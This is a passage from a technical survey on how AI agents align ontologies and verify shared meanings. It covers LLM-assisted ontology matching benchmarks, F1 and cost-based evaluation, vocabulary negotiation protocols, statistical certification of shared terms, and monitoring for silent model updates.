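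The sender and receiver should run on different models and have instructions from different companies, because two copies of one model may make the same guess and appear to understand each other. The orders have to include taxed goods, or a misreading would not show. The orders should also mix familiar terms with private ones, because Tuan and Sanyal's results suggest that definitions could help with private terms and hurt with familiar ones. Researchers would count format errors separately.

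Correct invoices don't prove that the receiver used the definition, since it may just assume that business prices exclude tax. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026) offers a way to check. It corrupts a part of an ontology that a task depends on, then repairs it, and measures how success changes. As controls, it rewords a part without changing its meaning and corrupts a part that the task never uses. To apply this method to the invoices, researchers could change the definition to "prices include tax" for the receiver alone. If the invoices stay the same, the receiver is ignoring the definition.

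Experiments on definitions built into tools need further controls. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) points out that removing a tool takes away both what it does and what it shows the agent, and separates the two with a read-only substitute that displays the same information. In its experiments on database queries, the two effects were sometimes large and opposite, so removing the tool appeared to make no difference. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (2026) includes a control that flags the same answers as the ontology but gives only a generic message. This is useful because an agent may improve simply from being told to try again.

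The test would have to be larger than most of those above. If definitions halved the share of misunderstood messages from 20 to 10 percent, researchers would need about 200 different orders in each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Repeating a few orders many times would not be enough, because it would show how much a model varies on those orders rather than how often it would misread new ones.

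## How are two different ontologies matched, and how accurate are language models at it?

A buyer and a supplier often have ontologies that different people wrote for different purposes. Their agents may notice that the ontologies differ, as two FIPA agents could by comparing the ontology field in their messages, but they still need to know which terms correspond. Language models are fairly good at recognising that two medical terms mean the same thing. They are much less reliable when one term is broader than the other, or when a term corresponds to a combination of several.

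### Matching two order ontologies by hand

An ontology alignment is a set of correspondences, each a claim about how two entities from different ontologies relate. In *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*, Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues (2026) write a correspondence as ⟨e₁, e₂, r, c⟩, where *e₁* and *e₂* are the entities, *r* is the relation between them, and *c* is a confidence, usually between 0 and 1. The relation is typically "equal to" (≡), "narrower than" (⊑) or "broader than" (⊒).

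Suppose that a buyer and a supplier of metal parts compare their terms and agree on five correspondences:

| Buyer's term | Relation | Supplier's term | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | equal to | Quantity | both count single items |
| Purchase order | equal to | Sales order | the same request, seen from either side |
| Ship-to address | equal to | Delivery address | both are where the goods go |
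| Unit price | equal to | Net price | both exclude tax |
| Fastener | broader than | Screw | every screw is a fastener, but so is every rivet |

The supplier's ontology also has a term "unit price", which includes tax. It doesn't appear in the table because it has the same name as the buyer's term but a different meaning.

The last row, ⟨Fastener, Screw, ⊒, 1⟩, allows translation in only one direction. The buyer's agent can safely record a screw offered by the supplier as a fastener, but the supplier's agent can't translate an order for fasteners as an order for screws, because the buyer may want rivets.

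### Precision, recall and F1

To score a matching system, researchers compare its alignment *M* with a reference alignment *R*, which comes from experts or from public resources. Precision is the share of the proposed correspondences that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct ones that the system found. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are:

precision = |M ∩ R| / |M|

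recall = |M ∩ R| / |R|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a program finds the first three correspondences in the table but also equates the two terms called "unit price". Three of its four proposals are correct, so precision is 75 percent. It found three of the five correct correspondences, so recall is 60 percent. Together these give an F1 of 66.7 on a scale of 0 to 100. If it also proposed that "fastener" equals "screw", F1 would fall to 60, because a correspondence with the wrong relation counts as an error.

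### Retrieve, judge, repair

A standard test asks systems to match an ontology of mouse anatomy with one of human anatomy. They contain 2,755 and 3,313 entities, which makes 9.1 million possible pairs. Current systems therefore work in stages:

1. They retrieve candidate pairs that have similar names or synonyms, or similar embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
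2. They accept or reject the clear cases by rule, and some have a language model judge the uncertain ones.
3. Some systems then repair the alignment. A program derives the logical consequences of both ontologies and the alignment together, and removes correspondences that lead to a contradiction.

For example, the buyer's ontology might have a rule that nothing is both a product and a service, and list "installation" as a service. The supplier might use "installation" for a kit of mounting parts, which is a product. If the alignment equates the two "installation" terms and the two "product" terms, the kit becomes both a product and a service. The program then drops one of the correspondences, usually the one with the lower confidence.

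Repair depends on what the ontologies state, so it would not catch the false match between the two unit prices unless one ontology stated that a price can't both include and exclude tax. A check of two ontologies also can't find conflicts that arise only among three or more.

### A language model as judge for LogMap

LogMap is an established matching system that compares names and structure and uses logical reasoning. It can pass uncertain pairs to an "oracle", traditionally a human expert. Lushnei and colleagues replaced the expert with a language model. In one example, the prompt gives the model two entities: "alveolus epithelium", which falls under "lung epithelium", and "Alveolar_Epithelium", which falls under "Epithelium". It also lists the known synonyms. The model must answer true or false to whether the two entities mean the same thing.

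The researchers tested 30 combinations of models and prompts on nine pairs of biomedical ontologies. Gemini 2.5 Flash performed best, using a prompt in everyday language that included synonyms. In the mouse and human test, the matching system LogMap flagged 259 candidate matches as uncertain, of which 165 were correct. Working alone, LogMap accepted all 259. The language model accepted 157 of the 165 correct matches and rejected 70 of the 94 wrong ones.

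Asking the model only about LogMap's uncertain pairs is very cheap. Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about 2 to 3 cents per 1,000 calls, so the 9,279 calls for one pass through all nine tests cost between 17 and 31 cents. Asking about every possible pair would cost between about $160 and $300 for the mouse and human test, and at least $170,000 for the largest pair of ontologies.

The overall alignment improved only slightly. Average precision rose from 81.1 to 85.1 percent, while recall fell from 69.1 to 68.3 percent, so F1 rose from 73.7 to 74.9. The language model can't recover a correspondence that isn't among the uncertain pairs LogMap passes to it. In a test with two disease vocabularies, OMIM and ORDO, only 172 of the 3,721 reference correspondences were among those pairs. Adding the language model raised recall from 44.8 to 47.6 percent.

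F1 improved on all nine tasks with the older Gemini 2.0 Flash but fell on two of them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Lushnei and colleagues write that it improved on every task. In the worse of the two, the model rejected more than half of the correct pairs it judged, and F1 dropped from 71.0 to 69.4.

They also simulated experts who answer wrongly at random. LogMap did about as well with the language model as with a simulated expert who is wrong 20 percent of the time, and significantly worse than with one who is wrong 10 percent of the time. No real experts took part, and real experts would probably make most of their mistakes on the hard cases rather than at random.

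The wording of the prompt made a large difference for one small model, Qwen3-8B. In the mouse and human test, it recognised 8 percent of the correct matches among the uncertain pairs when the prompt listed the names and parent categories in a structured layout, and 48 percent when the prompt gave the same kind of information in ordinary sentences.

### GenOM, KROMA and fine-tuning

*GenOM* (Song, Chen and Schmidt, 2026) uses a language model from the start, whereas LogMap uses one only at the end. A small model first writes a definition of every concept from its name, synonyms and parent categories. For each concept, the system then uses embeddings of these definitions to retrieve the ten most similar concepts in the other ontology. A larger model judges whether each pair matches, answering yes or no. GenOM keeps a pair only if the probability of "yes" and the similarity of the embeddings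 are both high enough. It then adds the results of two simple name matchers.

GenOM averaged an F1 of 78.5 on five biomedical tests. Song and colleagues report a lead of about 7 points over LogMap with a language model, but they took LogMap's results from Lushnei and colleagues' paper, which didn't use the official benchmark's scoring method. With LogMap's official 2025 scores, the lead is 3.4 points, and LogMap is slightly ahead on three of the five tests.

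Generated definitions are also risky for business messages. A language model can use general medical knowledge to add useful detail to the bare name of a disease. But if it had to define a company's "unit price" from the name alone, it could only give the usual meaning, which may differ from the company's.

KROMA, by Nguyen, Barcelos and colleagues (2025), adds information from neighbouring concepts and outside sources to the language model's prompt. It then groups two concepts together only if their neighbours in the two ontologies also match. Removing the added information lowered F1 by 3.5 to 8.4 points across six datasets, and removing the check on neighbours lowered it by 1.1 to 3.7 points.

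KROMA's F1 of 98.6 on two disease vocabularies, NCIT and DOID, is not directly comparable with GenOM's 90.1 on the same pair, because the tests differ. Nguyen, Barcelos and colleagues sampled 20 concepts that have a match and 20 that don't, and gave KROMA 25 candidates for each. The correct match, where one existed, was always among the candidates, so the score doesn't account for matches that retrieval would have missed. Even under these conditions, KROMA reached an F1 of only about 61 on two materials science ontologies.

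A third approach trains a model specifically for matching. In *Improving LLM-based Ontology Matching with fine-tuning on synthetic data*, Sousa, Lima and Trojahn (2026) used one language model to generate 6,650 pairs of small ontologies with their alignments, then trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on these examples. To make generation easier, the first model usually wrote the alignment first and then two ontologies to fit it.

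On five datasets, the training raised the small model's average F1 for one-to-one correspondences from 3 to 25. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without this training averaged 31. The trained model scored zero on all five datasets for correspondences that involve combinations of concepts, apparently because it had learned to produce only one-to-one matches.

### Results from the 2025 evaluation campaign

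The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has compared matching systems on common tests since 2004. In 2025, it had 12 tracks and 20 participating systems (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025, *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025*). Two of the systems, Lushnei and colleagues' LogMap-LLM and Agent-OM, prompt large language models. Agent-OM took part for the first time, and its main version used commercial models (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, 2025, *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025*).

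The table shows F1 scores on the tracks that at least one of the two entered. The five biomedical rows come from the version of the test without training examples.

| Test | Agent-OM | LogMap-LLM | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse and human anatomy | 92.0 | 89.9 | Matcha, 94.1 |
| Conference organisation | 61 | – | ALIN, 65 |
| Diseases (NCIT and DOID) | 75.3 | 90.7 | LogMap-Bio, 90.8 |
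| Diseases (OMIM and ORDO) | 37.5 | 62.6 | LogMap-Bio, 71.5 |
| Body parts | – | 68.2 | BERTMap, 79.0 |
| Drugs | 44.6 | 76.0 | Matcha, 75.2 |
| Tumours | 21.1 | 78.2 | LogMap-Bio, 77.1 |
| Circular economy | 60.3 | – | LogMap, 64.6 |
| Digital humanities | 43 | – | Matcha, 64 |
| Archaeology, four languages | 33 | – | LogMap-Bio, 26 |

The systems that prompt a language model came first on three of the ten tests, and two of those wins were by about a point. LogMap-LLM beat ordinary LogMap on all five biomedical tests, by 1.5 to 4.6 points. But LogMap-Bio, which uses other biomedical ontologies as intermediaries and no language model, did slightly better on average than LogMap-LLM. Good reference ontologies can evidently replace a language model where they exist, but few companies have anything similar for their own terms.

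High scores can also reflect easy matches. In the anatomy test, a program that matches only identical names reaches an F1 of 76.6 because 62 percent of the correct correspondences pair identical names. Matcha found 82 percent of the correspondences whose names differ, Agent-OM 70 percent and LogMap-LLM 59 percent.

Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues conclude that existing methods have reached a plateau on the long-running tests. Most of the language models in these studies were small or inexpensive, and newer ones may do better. OAEI (2026) scheduled the next results for 30 September 2026, but there doesn't seem to be a published overview yet.

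### Broader terms and combinations of terms

Most OAEI tracks ask only for pairs of equal concepts. In 2025, a new track called Beyond Equivalence also asked for broader, narrower and overlapping ones. Half of its datasets come from product classifications like those companies use in trade, so they resemble agents' orders more than mouse anatomy does. Equal concepts are rare in these datasets. Between the GPC and UNSPSC classifications, for example, only 255 of 19,620 correspondences are equal concepts, and more than 90 percent of the rest are overlaps.

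The best average F1 on the product classifications was 9.1. With partial credit for related categories, the best score was still only 12.7. Neither Agent-OM nor LogMap-LLM took part, so these figures show how hard the task is for existing matching systems rather than for language models.

*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Macilenti and colleagues applied a language-model prompting method from the OAEI benchmarks to a larger, unpublished alignment. The method lost most of its accuracy and failed on pairs in which one concept was broader than the other. Macilenti and colleagues attributed the drop to these pairs and to the larger number of candidates.

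Accuracy is also low for complex correspondences, in which a concept in one ontology equals a combination of concepts in the other. For example, if one conference ontology has a class "accepted paper" and another has only papers and decisions, an accepted paper corresponds to a paper whose decision is an acceptance. Sousa and colleagues give the example of a full name, which equals a first name and a last name joined in the right order.

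Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters was the best language model overall on complex correspondences, but its F1 ranged from only 7 to 28 across the five datasets, even though Sousa and colleagues had selected the relevant parts of each ontology by hand. Older systems that don't prompt a language model also did poorly, scoring at most 34.

Prices often need correspondences of this kind. The supplier's unit price equals the buyer's unit price multiplied by one plus the tax rate, so the two terms aren't equivalent, and neither is broader than the other. A system that can propose only equal pairs must either leave them unmatched or match them wrongly. Zhu and Madnick's conversion rules solve the problem for currency, scale and tax, but people had to write them.

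### Were the answers in the training data?

Many of the reference alignments are public, and the anatomy test has been in use since 2007, so a language model may have seen the answers. Lushnei and colleagues tested this by giving a model only the identifiers of two entities, without their names, and asking whether the entities were equal. The answer files consist of such pairs of identifiers, so a model that had memorised them should have done well. The model scored about 0.01 on a scale where 0 means no ability to tell right from wrong and 1 means perfect.

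This is good evidence against simple memorisation of the answer files. A model could still have learned the same facts in another form, for example from public lists of medical synonyms. The reference answers for the biomedical tests come from Mondo and UMLS, two public resources that link terms from different vocabularies.

Such knowledge is useful to a hospital because it will also help with the hospital's real data. It becomes a problem when someone uses the scores to predict how well a model will match two companies' private terms. The drop that Macilenti and colleagues found is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that the model had relied on memorised answers, because their test was also larger and contained harder relations.

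Lushnei and colleagues call for tests with hidden answers, which a few OAEI tracks already have in part. A test for business use should also include terms with no counterpart, because a system that always picks the most similar term will get them wrong. A new OAEI track on defence and security ontologies includes a task in which systems may answer that no candidate matches (OAEI, 2026).

### What an F1 score means for live messages

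F1 gives every correspondence equal weight, but agents use some terms in every message and others hardly ever. The program in the earlier example scored 66.7 and confused the two unit prices. If an item is priced at 100 euros plus 20 percent tax, treating the 100 euros as already including tax costs the supplier 16.67 euros per item.

A second program might match the prices correctly but equate "fastener" with "screw" and miss the delivery address. It would also have three correct proposals out of four and find three of the five correct correspondences, so its F1 would be the same, 66.7. Suppose one order in 200 asks for fasteners in general, and correcting a mistaken shipment of screws costs 50 euros. The false match then costs an average of 25 cents per order.

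A more useful measure for live messages is the expected cost of errors per message:

expected cost = Σ fᵢ × qᵢ × kᵢ

Here *fᵢ* is the average number of times term *i* occurs in a message, *qᵢ* is the probability that its translation is wrong, and *kᵢ* is the harm done by one such error. Even if all errors do equal harm, a message with more translated terms is more likely to contain one. If each translation has a 90 percent chance of being correct and errors are independent, about 35 percent of messages with ten translated terms are entirely correct.

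F1 also gives equal weight to precision and recall, although a missing correspondence is usually less dangerous than a wrong one. If a term has no counterpart in the alignment, software can stop the message and ask for help, but a wrong correspondence causes the message to be misinterpreted. The F0.5 score, which gives more weight to precision, can therefore be a better guide. On the OAEI's conference test, ALIN had the best F1, 65, but its F0.5 was only 63. LogMap and Matcha had F0.5 scores of 71, and a simple comparison of spelling scored 66.

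Agents could use only high-confidence correspondences, but the confidence scores need testing first. In the OAEI's circular economy test, all of Matcha's highest-confidence correspondences were wrong, and most of LogMap's lowest-confidence ones were right.

A correct alignment also doesn't guarantee that two agents will act alike. Vernie and Grabmair had nine language models turn ten provisions of EU law into decision trees, and another model matched the concepts in them. Trees whose structures mostly matched still led to different decisions in many cases. For instance, the models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits police from using AI to categorise people by race from biometric data. Gruber's behavioural test would detect such differences. Two trading companies could apply it to sample orders, starting with the terms that are most frequent or most expensive to get wrong.

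## How can agents settle a shared meaning and test that they have one?

Most matching systems need both ontologies in advance. But two companies' agents may first meet during a transaction, and neither company may want to share its whole ontology. Such agents can negotiate the few terms they need, then test whether they apply those terms the same way.

### The smallest vocabulary that will do

In *Optimal communication vocabularies and heterogeneous ontologies*, Van Diggelen, Beun and colleagues consider agents that share only a small set of basic terms. Their example has 14, such as "vehicle", "shelter", "communication device" and "weighs more than one kilogram". Each agent uses these to define its private terms. A phone dealer's agent has one term for green phones and another for yellow phones, while a camper rental agent distinguishes three kinds of camper.

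Messages written only in basic terms would be long, so Van Diggelen and colleagues look for a short list of extra shared terms. The sender may replace a private term with a more general shared one, provided the receiver can still draw the same conclusions about its own terms. "Light communication device" can replace the terms for both kinds of phone, since it lets the camper agent rule out every camper. "Artifact" is too general, because a camper is an artifact too. Van Diggelen and colleagues call a vocabulary lossless if it always allows such a replacement, and optimal if no smaller lossless one exists.

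One extra term is enough for these two agents. Adding a travel agent that deals in campers and hotels raises the number to three. Adding a second phone dealer raises it to four if all four agents share one vocabulary, but each agent has to learn only three terms if each pair can use its own vocabulary.

By this standard, the word "price" in an order is too general when the supplier distinguishes prices with tax from prices without it. But the standard depends on the distinctions the receiver already makes. If the supplier's agent has only one concept of price, a vocabulary that ignores tax is lossless for that agent, and the invoice can still be wrong. The paper is purely theoretical, so it does not settle how agents would find the optimal vocabulary in conversation.

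### Ask, define, show examples

In *ANEMONE* (2006), van Diggelen, Beun and colleagues did without the shared basic terms. Their agents represented four news providers (the BBC, Moreover, Reuters and Yahoo) that sort articles into different topics. The agents start with an ordinary message and take a more expensive step only if it fails:

1. The sender normally uses the most specific shared term that covers what it means. The receiver asks for something more specific if the article might belong to one of its narrower topics.
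2. If the agents share no suitable term, the sender defines a new one by its relation to terms they do share. For example, business news is separate from both sports and science news.
3. If the definition leaves any relation open, the sender provides articles that belong to the topic and articles that don't. The receiver sorts them with classifiers, which are programs it has trained on its own articles.

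The receiver treats its topic as equal to the new one if its classifier accepts at least 75 percent of the positive examples and rejects at least 75 percent of the negative ones. If the classifier accepts enough positive examples but also too many negative ones, the receiver's topic is broader. If it accepts 40 percent or fewer of the positive examples, the receiver treats the topics as separate.

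When Yahoo's agent explained "Science News" in this way, the classifier for Reuters' topic "Science" accepted 76 percent of the positive examples and rejected all the negative ones, so the Reuters agent concluded that the topics were equal. If the classifier had accepted only 74 percent, the agent would have recorded its own topic as narrower.

In another exchange, Yahoo's agent had an article about the NBA, the American basketball league, and told Moreover's agent that the article was about sports. Moreover's agent had a topic for basketball but none for sports, so it asked for a more specific term. After seeing examples, it concluded that "NBA" was narrower than "basketball" and filed the article under basketball. A method that only matched terms with the same meaning would have found no match.

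These dialogues show that the procedure works, but van Diggelen and colleagues did not measure how often it goes wrong. In one dialogue, Moreover's agent concluded that sports only overlaps with basketball, when in fact sports includes basketball. The researchers chose tolerant thresholds because a few misfiled articles do little harm, but errors in prices would do more.

### Learning a term by doing a task

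Kondylidis, Tiddi and ten Teije (2023), in *Establishing Shared Query Understanding in an Open Multi-Agent System*, judge understanding by whether one agent can do a job for another. In their example, a doctoral student wants to find senior researchers in a conference database but doesn't know how the database labels them. She acts as the teacher, and the database agent is the learner. They repeat three steps:

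1. The teacher names two people whom both sides know, one who is a senior researcher and one who isn't.
2. The learner looks up both. A property that only the senior researcher has gains a point, and a property that both have loses one. The learner then returns everyone whose properties have a positive total.
3. An outside judge who knows the full answer scores the result and tells only the teacher. The learner therefore can't find the answer by trial and error.

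In the experiments, programs with different conference ontologies acted as teacher and learner. The smaller dataset allowed 126 queries and the larger one 226. After a handful of examples, every combination of teaching and learning methods reached more than 80 percent precision and around 90 percent recall. But a stricter learner, which used formal logic to derive what the query implied, missed more results as it received more examples. Kondylidis and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the databases. They also found that the teacher and learner were more likely to interpret an example differently if it seemed especially informative.

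Kondylidis, Tiddi and ten Teije (2025), in *A framework for establishing shared, task-oriented understanding in hybrid open multi-agent systems*, argue that agents need only understand terms similarly enough for the task at hand. How similar that is depends on the task. At 80 percent precision, one result in five is wrong, which may be acceptable for a list of researchers but not for invoices. Limiting agreement to what the task needs is a sensible way to save effort, but success at one task may not carry over to another. For example, agents that can invoice untaxed goods may not be able to invoice taxed ones.

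### Negotiating with a language model

A language model can replace the hand-built classifiers and scoring rules. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Assisted Multi-Agent Dialogue for Ontology Alignment*, had two agents negotiate one correspondence at a time. One agent picks a term from its ontology. The other retrieves similar terms from its own, has a language model choose the best match and some alternatives, and proposes them. The first agent then retrieves its own terms that resemble the proposals, and the model selects the final pair, which may not include the term the first agent originally picked. Neither agent has to disclose its whole ontology, and people can follow each decision step by step.

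On the mouse and human anatomy test, the dialogue took almost two hours and about 3,770 model calls. Zhang and colleagues report a precision of 54.4 percent, a recall of 59.9 percent and an F1 of 66.6 percent. The F1 figure must be a mistake, since F1 always lies between precision and recall. The other two figures give an F1 of 57.0 percent, well below the 76.6 percent that a program reaches on this test by matching identical names. Newer models would probably do better than the early one used here. But the second agent also cannot object to the final choice, so the dialogue is closer to a joint search than to an argument.

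Agents can negotiate the format of their messages too. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (2024) presents Agora, in which agents use ordinary language to agree on structured protocols and then communicate through them. In a demonstration with 100 agents, this cost a fifth as much as using natural language alone. Yuan and colleagues describe a similar negotiation in another protocol, LMOS, as "a form of deep semantic alignment". That description seems too strong, because agents can agree on a protocol without testing whether they understand its terms the same way.

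### Testing a term on shared events

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, by Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, proposes a test of whether agents share a meaning. It applies the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's idea of describing a term's meaning through the situations that prompt a speaker to accept or reject it. Like Gruber's test for commitment to an ontology, the test is based only on what agents do.

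Both agents receive the same events, which can be texts, images or transactions. For each event and term, an agent assents (the term applies), dissents (it doesn't) or gives a neutral verdict. A public ledger records every verdict so outsiders can check the calculation. If one agent assents and the other dissents, that counts as a contradiction.

Applied to the term "stable" from the substation example, the test might produce these verdicts:

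| Event | Grid agent | Communications agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired and cleared for full load | assent | assent | agreement |
| Still without power | dissent | dissent | agreement |
| Within technical limits, not cleared for full load | assent | dissent | contradiction |
| Sensor readings incomplete | dissent | neutral | no comparison |

Only the third event reveals the misunderstanding. If the test used only repaired substations and substations without power, "stable" would pass.

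For each term, the procedure counts the comparisons (*k*), which are events on which both agents took a side, and the contradictions among them (*c*). The contradiction rate is *c/k*. Coverage is *k* divided by the number of events on which at least one agent took a side. In the table, *k* is 3, *c* is 1 and coverage is 3/4.

A low contradiction rate in a small sample may be luck. The procedure therefore calculates the Wilson upper bound, a standard statistical estimate of how high the true rate could plausibly be. With *p* = *c/k*, the bound is

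*u* = [*p* + *z*²/2*k* + *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*k* + *z*²/4*k*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*k*)

where *z* is about 1.645 for 95 percent confidence. A term becomes a certified term if *u* is no higher than a chosen threshold, such as 5 percent, and coverage is no lower than a chosen floor. For decisions on which they must agree, the agents then use only certified terms. They may still use the rest for exploration and messages with little at stake.

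Schoenegger and colleagues set the coverage floor at 10 percent in their simulations, which is very lenient. A term could pass even if one agent was neutral on nine out of ten events that the other was sure about.

### How much a certificate guarantees

If the agents never contradict each other, the bound simplifies to *z*²/(*k* + *z*²). It is 5.04 percent after 51 comparisons and 4.95 percent after 52, so a term needs 52 comparisons without a contradiction to pass at a 5 percent threshold. One contradiction in 60 comparisons gives a bound of 7.1 percent, so the term fails.

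For each number of contradictions allowed, the table shows the smallest number of comparisons required and how likely a term is to pass a test of that size if its true contradiction rate is 5 percent or 2 percent.

| Contradictions allowed | Comparisons needed | Passes with a true rate of 5% | Passes with a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 6.9% | 35% |
| 1 | 87 | 6.4% | 48% |
| 2 | 118 | 6.2% | 58% |

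Schoenegger and colleagues state as a theorem that a certified term's true contradiction rate is within the threshold with at least 95 percent probability. The guarantee is only approximate, because it relies on the Wilson bound, an approximation that is slightly too optimistic here. A term with a true rate of exactly 5 percent gets through 52 comparisons without a contradiction with probability 0.95⁵², or about 6.9 percent. Terms just above the threshold pass almost as often, though they should pass at most 5 percent of the time. Requiring 59 clean comparisons instead of 52 would fix this case.

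The theorem's wording is a bigger problem. The calculation limits how often a bad term passes, not how often a term that passed is bad. Suppose a vocabulary has 100 terms, of which 90 cause contradictions at a true rate just above 5 percent and 10 never cause one. After 52 comparisons each, about 6 of the 90 pass along with all 10 of the others, so more than a third of the certified terms exceed the threshold. But they exceed it only slightly, and a term with a true rate of 20 percent would pass about once in 100,000 tests.

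The guarantee also applies to each term separately, so a decision that uses more terms has a higher risk of contradiction, just as a message with more translated terms does.

A certificate can be almost no evidence of shared meaning when a term rarely applies, because the test counts it as agreement when both agents say the term doesn't apply. Suppose the buyer's agent considers 2 percent of orders fraudulent and the supplier's agent never considers any order fraudulent. They disagree about every order that the buyer's agent considers fraudulent, but their contradiction rate is only 2 percent. In a test with 500 comparisons, the term would pass about 97 percent of the time. Testers could prevent this by including many events that at least one agent thinks the term applies to.

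### Fewer disagreements, but also fewer terms

Schoenegger and colleagues first tested the procedure on simulated agents with six colour terms and a 5 percent threshold. They added random noise that turned 5 percent of verdicts neutral and reversed 1 percent of the rest. The table shows how often the agents contradicted each other on new events, first with all six terms and then with only the certified terms.

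| Simulated agents | All terms | Certified terms only | Average number certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| Different on some terms | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| Random meanings | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

The reduction comes entirely from dropping terms. Certification doesn't change what either agent means by a term, so one that caused trouble before the test would cause just as much afterwards if the agents kept using it. With random meanings, no term passed in 95 of 100 runs, so the 1.8 percent presumably comes from the other five, in which the agents may have agreed by chance. An empty vocabulary is the right result for agents with random meanings, but they can't use it to coordinate.

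Even identical agents lost more than a third of their vocabulary. If each agent makes random mistakes 1 percent of the time, the two contradict each other about 2 percent of the time, and a term with that rate often fails a test with few comparisons. More comparisons would keep most of these terms. With 500, a term can have up to 16 contradictions and still pass, so a term with a true rate of 2 percent nearly always passes.

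The only test on language models used two copies of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model. The researchers trained each copy on 150 examples of content moderation, with different proportions of labels so that the copies would apply the terms differently. The threshold for passing was a contradiction rate of 6 percent. Of the six terms, "benign" passed with no contradictions and "sensitive" passed with a rate of 2 percent, while "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate" failed. On 50 new events, the contradiction rate was 5.3 percent with all six terms and 2.6 percent with only the two that passed.

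Two terms and 50 events allow at most 100 comparisons, so the 2.6 percent is only one or two contradictions. One more contradiction would have raised the rate to about 4 or 5 percent. The choice of threshold may also have mattered. At a 5 percent threshold, "sensitive" would have needed at least 118 comparisons, and the test set contained only 120 events.

The remaining terms are also of little use for the job, since two moderation agents that aren't allowed to rely on "harmful", "spam" or "escalate" can't do much moderation together. The researchers recommend thresholds of 2 to 5 percent where safety is critical and 10 to 20 percent for exploration, but no threshold can supply a missing term; somebody has to repair its meaning.

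### When a model changes

A certificate describes two agents at the time of the test. An update to either model, further training or new kinds of events can cause semantic drift. Schoenegger and colleagues therefore propose recertification, in which agents repeat the test at intervals on fresh events and remove any term that no longer passes.

Recertification can only shrink the vocabulary, so they also sketch a way to renegotiate removed terms. The agent that has given more assents and dissents for a removed term counts as more "entrenched", and the other agent adopts its reading. If the term then passes a new test, it returns to the vocabulary.

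One simulation tested recertification and renegotiation by changing the meaning of a term after ten rounds. When the agents kept their old list of certified terms, contradictions rose from 2.2 to 4.6 percent. Recertification brought the rate back to about 2 percent but shortened the list from an average of 4.4 terms to 3.5. Renegotiation then brought the average back up to 4.0 terms.

Each term needs its own test because the average can stay below the 5 percent threshold after a term has drifted, as it does here at 4.6 percent. If the agents used all certified terms equally often and only one had drifted, that term's contradiction rate must have been around 13 percent.

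Entrenchment is a weak reason to prefer one reading, since an agent may have given more verdicts only because it has been in service longer. If the communications agent had judged more reports than the grid agent, both would come to use "stable" to mean "fixed". It is also unclear how an agent built on a language model would adopt the other's reading. The obvious method is to add a written definition to the agent's context, but the agent may not follow it reliably.

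Testing on a fixed schedule can miss changes to a model for weeks. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 model endpoints (the addresses at which companies offer their models) over more than four months. Each check recorded the model's probabilities for a single token. Software compared successive groups of 24 checks and reported a change only if the difference was far outside the endpoint's usual variation. The results suggest that undisclosed changes are widespread, even for open models. However, a shift in probabilities doesn't necessarily change any verdict, and there was no full record of real updates to check the alarms against.

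One case suggests that a silent model update can have large effects. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o to evaluate agents that adapt to its judgements. The effect under study averaged 1.18 in eight runs in May 2026 and exactly zero in eight runs of the same test in June. The researchers had checked that the procedure and the endpoint were the same, and they consider a silent update the only plausible explanation. However, a fault in the test software could also produce eight results of exactly zero.

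A lightweight monitor could signal when to recertify. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) proposes repeatedly sending a fixed set of prompts to an endpoint and accumulating evidence of change with a statistical method that lets the operator check the results at any time. With an ordinary test, each extra check would raise the chance of a false alarm. But a monitor can't replace testing the terms themselves, because *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single signal that generally predicts which answers will get worse.

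Comparing the two agents with each other can also miss a change. If both run on the same model, an update may shift their readings in the same direction, and the contradiction rate stays low. Older contracts and records that contain the term would then no longer mean to the agents what they meant when somebody wrote them. *RADE* (2026) has a simple measure for changes in a single system, namely the share of requests for which the new version chooses a different outcome from the old one:

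*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is the outcome that version *t* chooses for request *x*. With a ledger of old verdicts, each agent could judge past events again and compare its new verdicts with its earlier ones. A change isn't necessarily bad, so somebody has to inspect the cases where the verdict changed. The measure also misses changes in content when the type of outcome stays the same. For example, the communications agent might give the same verdicts on "stable" as before but write a different announcement.

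Agents can't test shared meaning often, because even the smallest test takes 104 verdicts per term, or 5,200 for a vocabulary of 50 terms. By contrast, in *The Cost of Saying Hello*, Varshney (2026) measured 61 milliseconds for the setup exchange before an A2A client sends its first task, over a simulated connection with a 50-millisecond round trip. Agents would therefore have to certify terms beforehand and look up the stored result when they connect. They would also need to know whether the other agent had changed since then, and current protocols don't reliably provide that information. In one of Varshney's tests, an A2A client completed tasks with an agent that advertised a made-up protocol version, 99.0.0. Even a correct protocol version doesn't identify the model behind the agent.

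### Compound terms, larger groups and dishonest answers

The certification procedure tests single terms, but messages combine them. Schoenegger and colleagues point out that two agents can pass the tests for "high" and "risk" and still disagree about what is "high-risk". Testing "high-risk" as a single term would solve this case, but no test can include every combination.

A term's meaning can also depend on context, as with "sensitive" in medicine and in politics. If one agent distinguishes the two uses and the other doesn't, the term should fail a test that includes both medical and political events. A certificate based on medical events alone is little evidence that the agents share the term's meaning in political messages.

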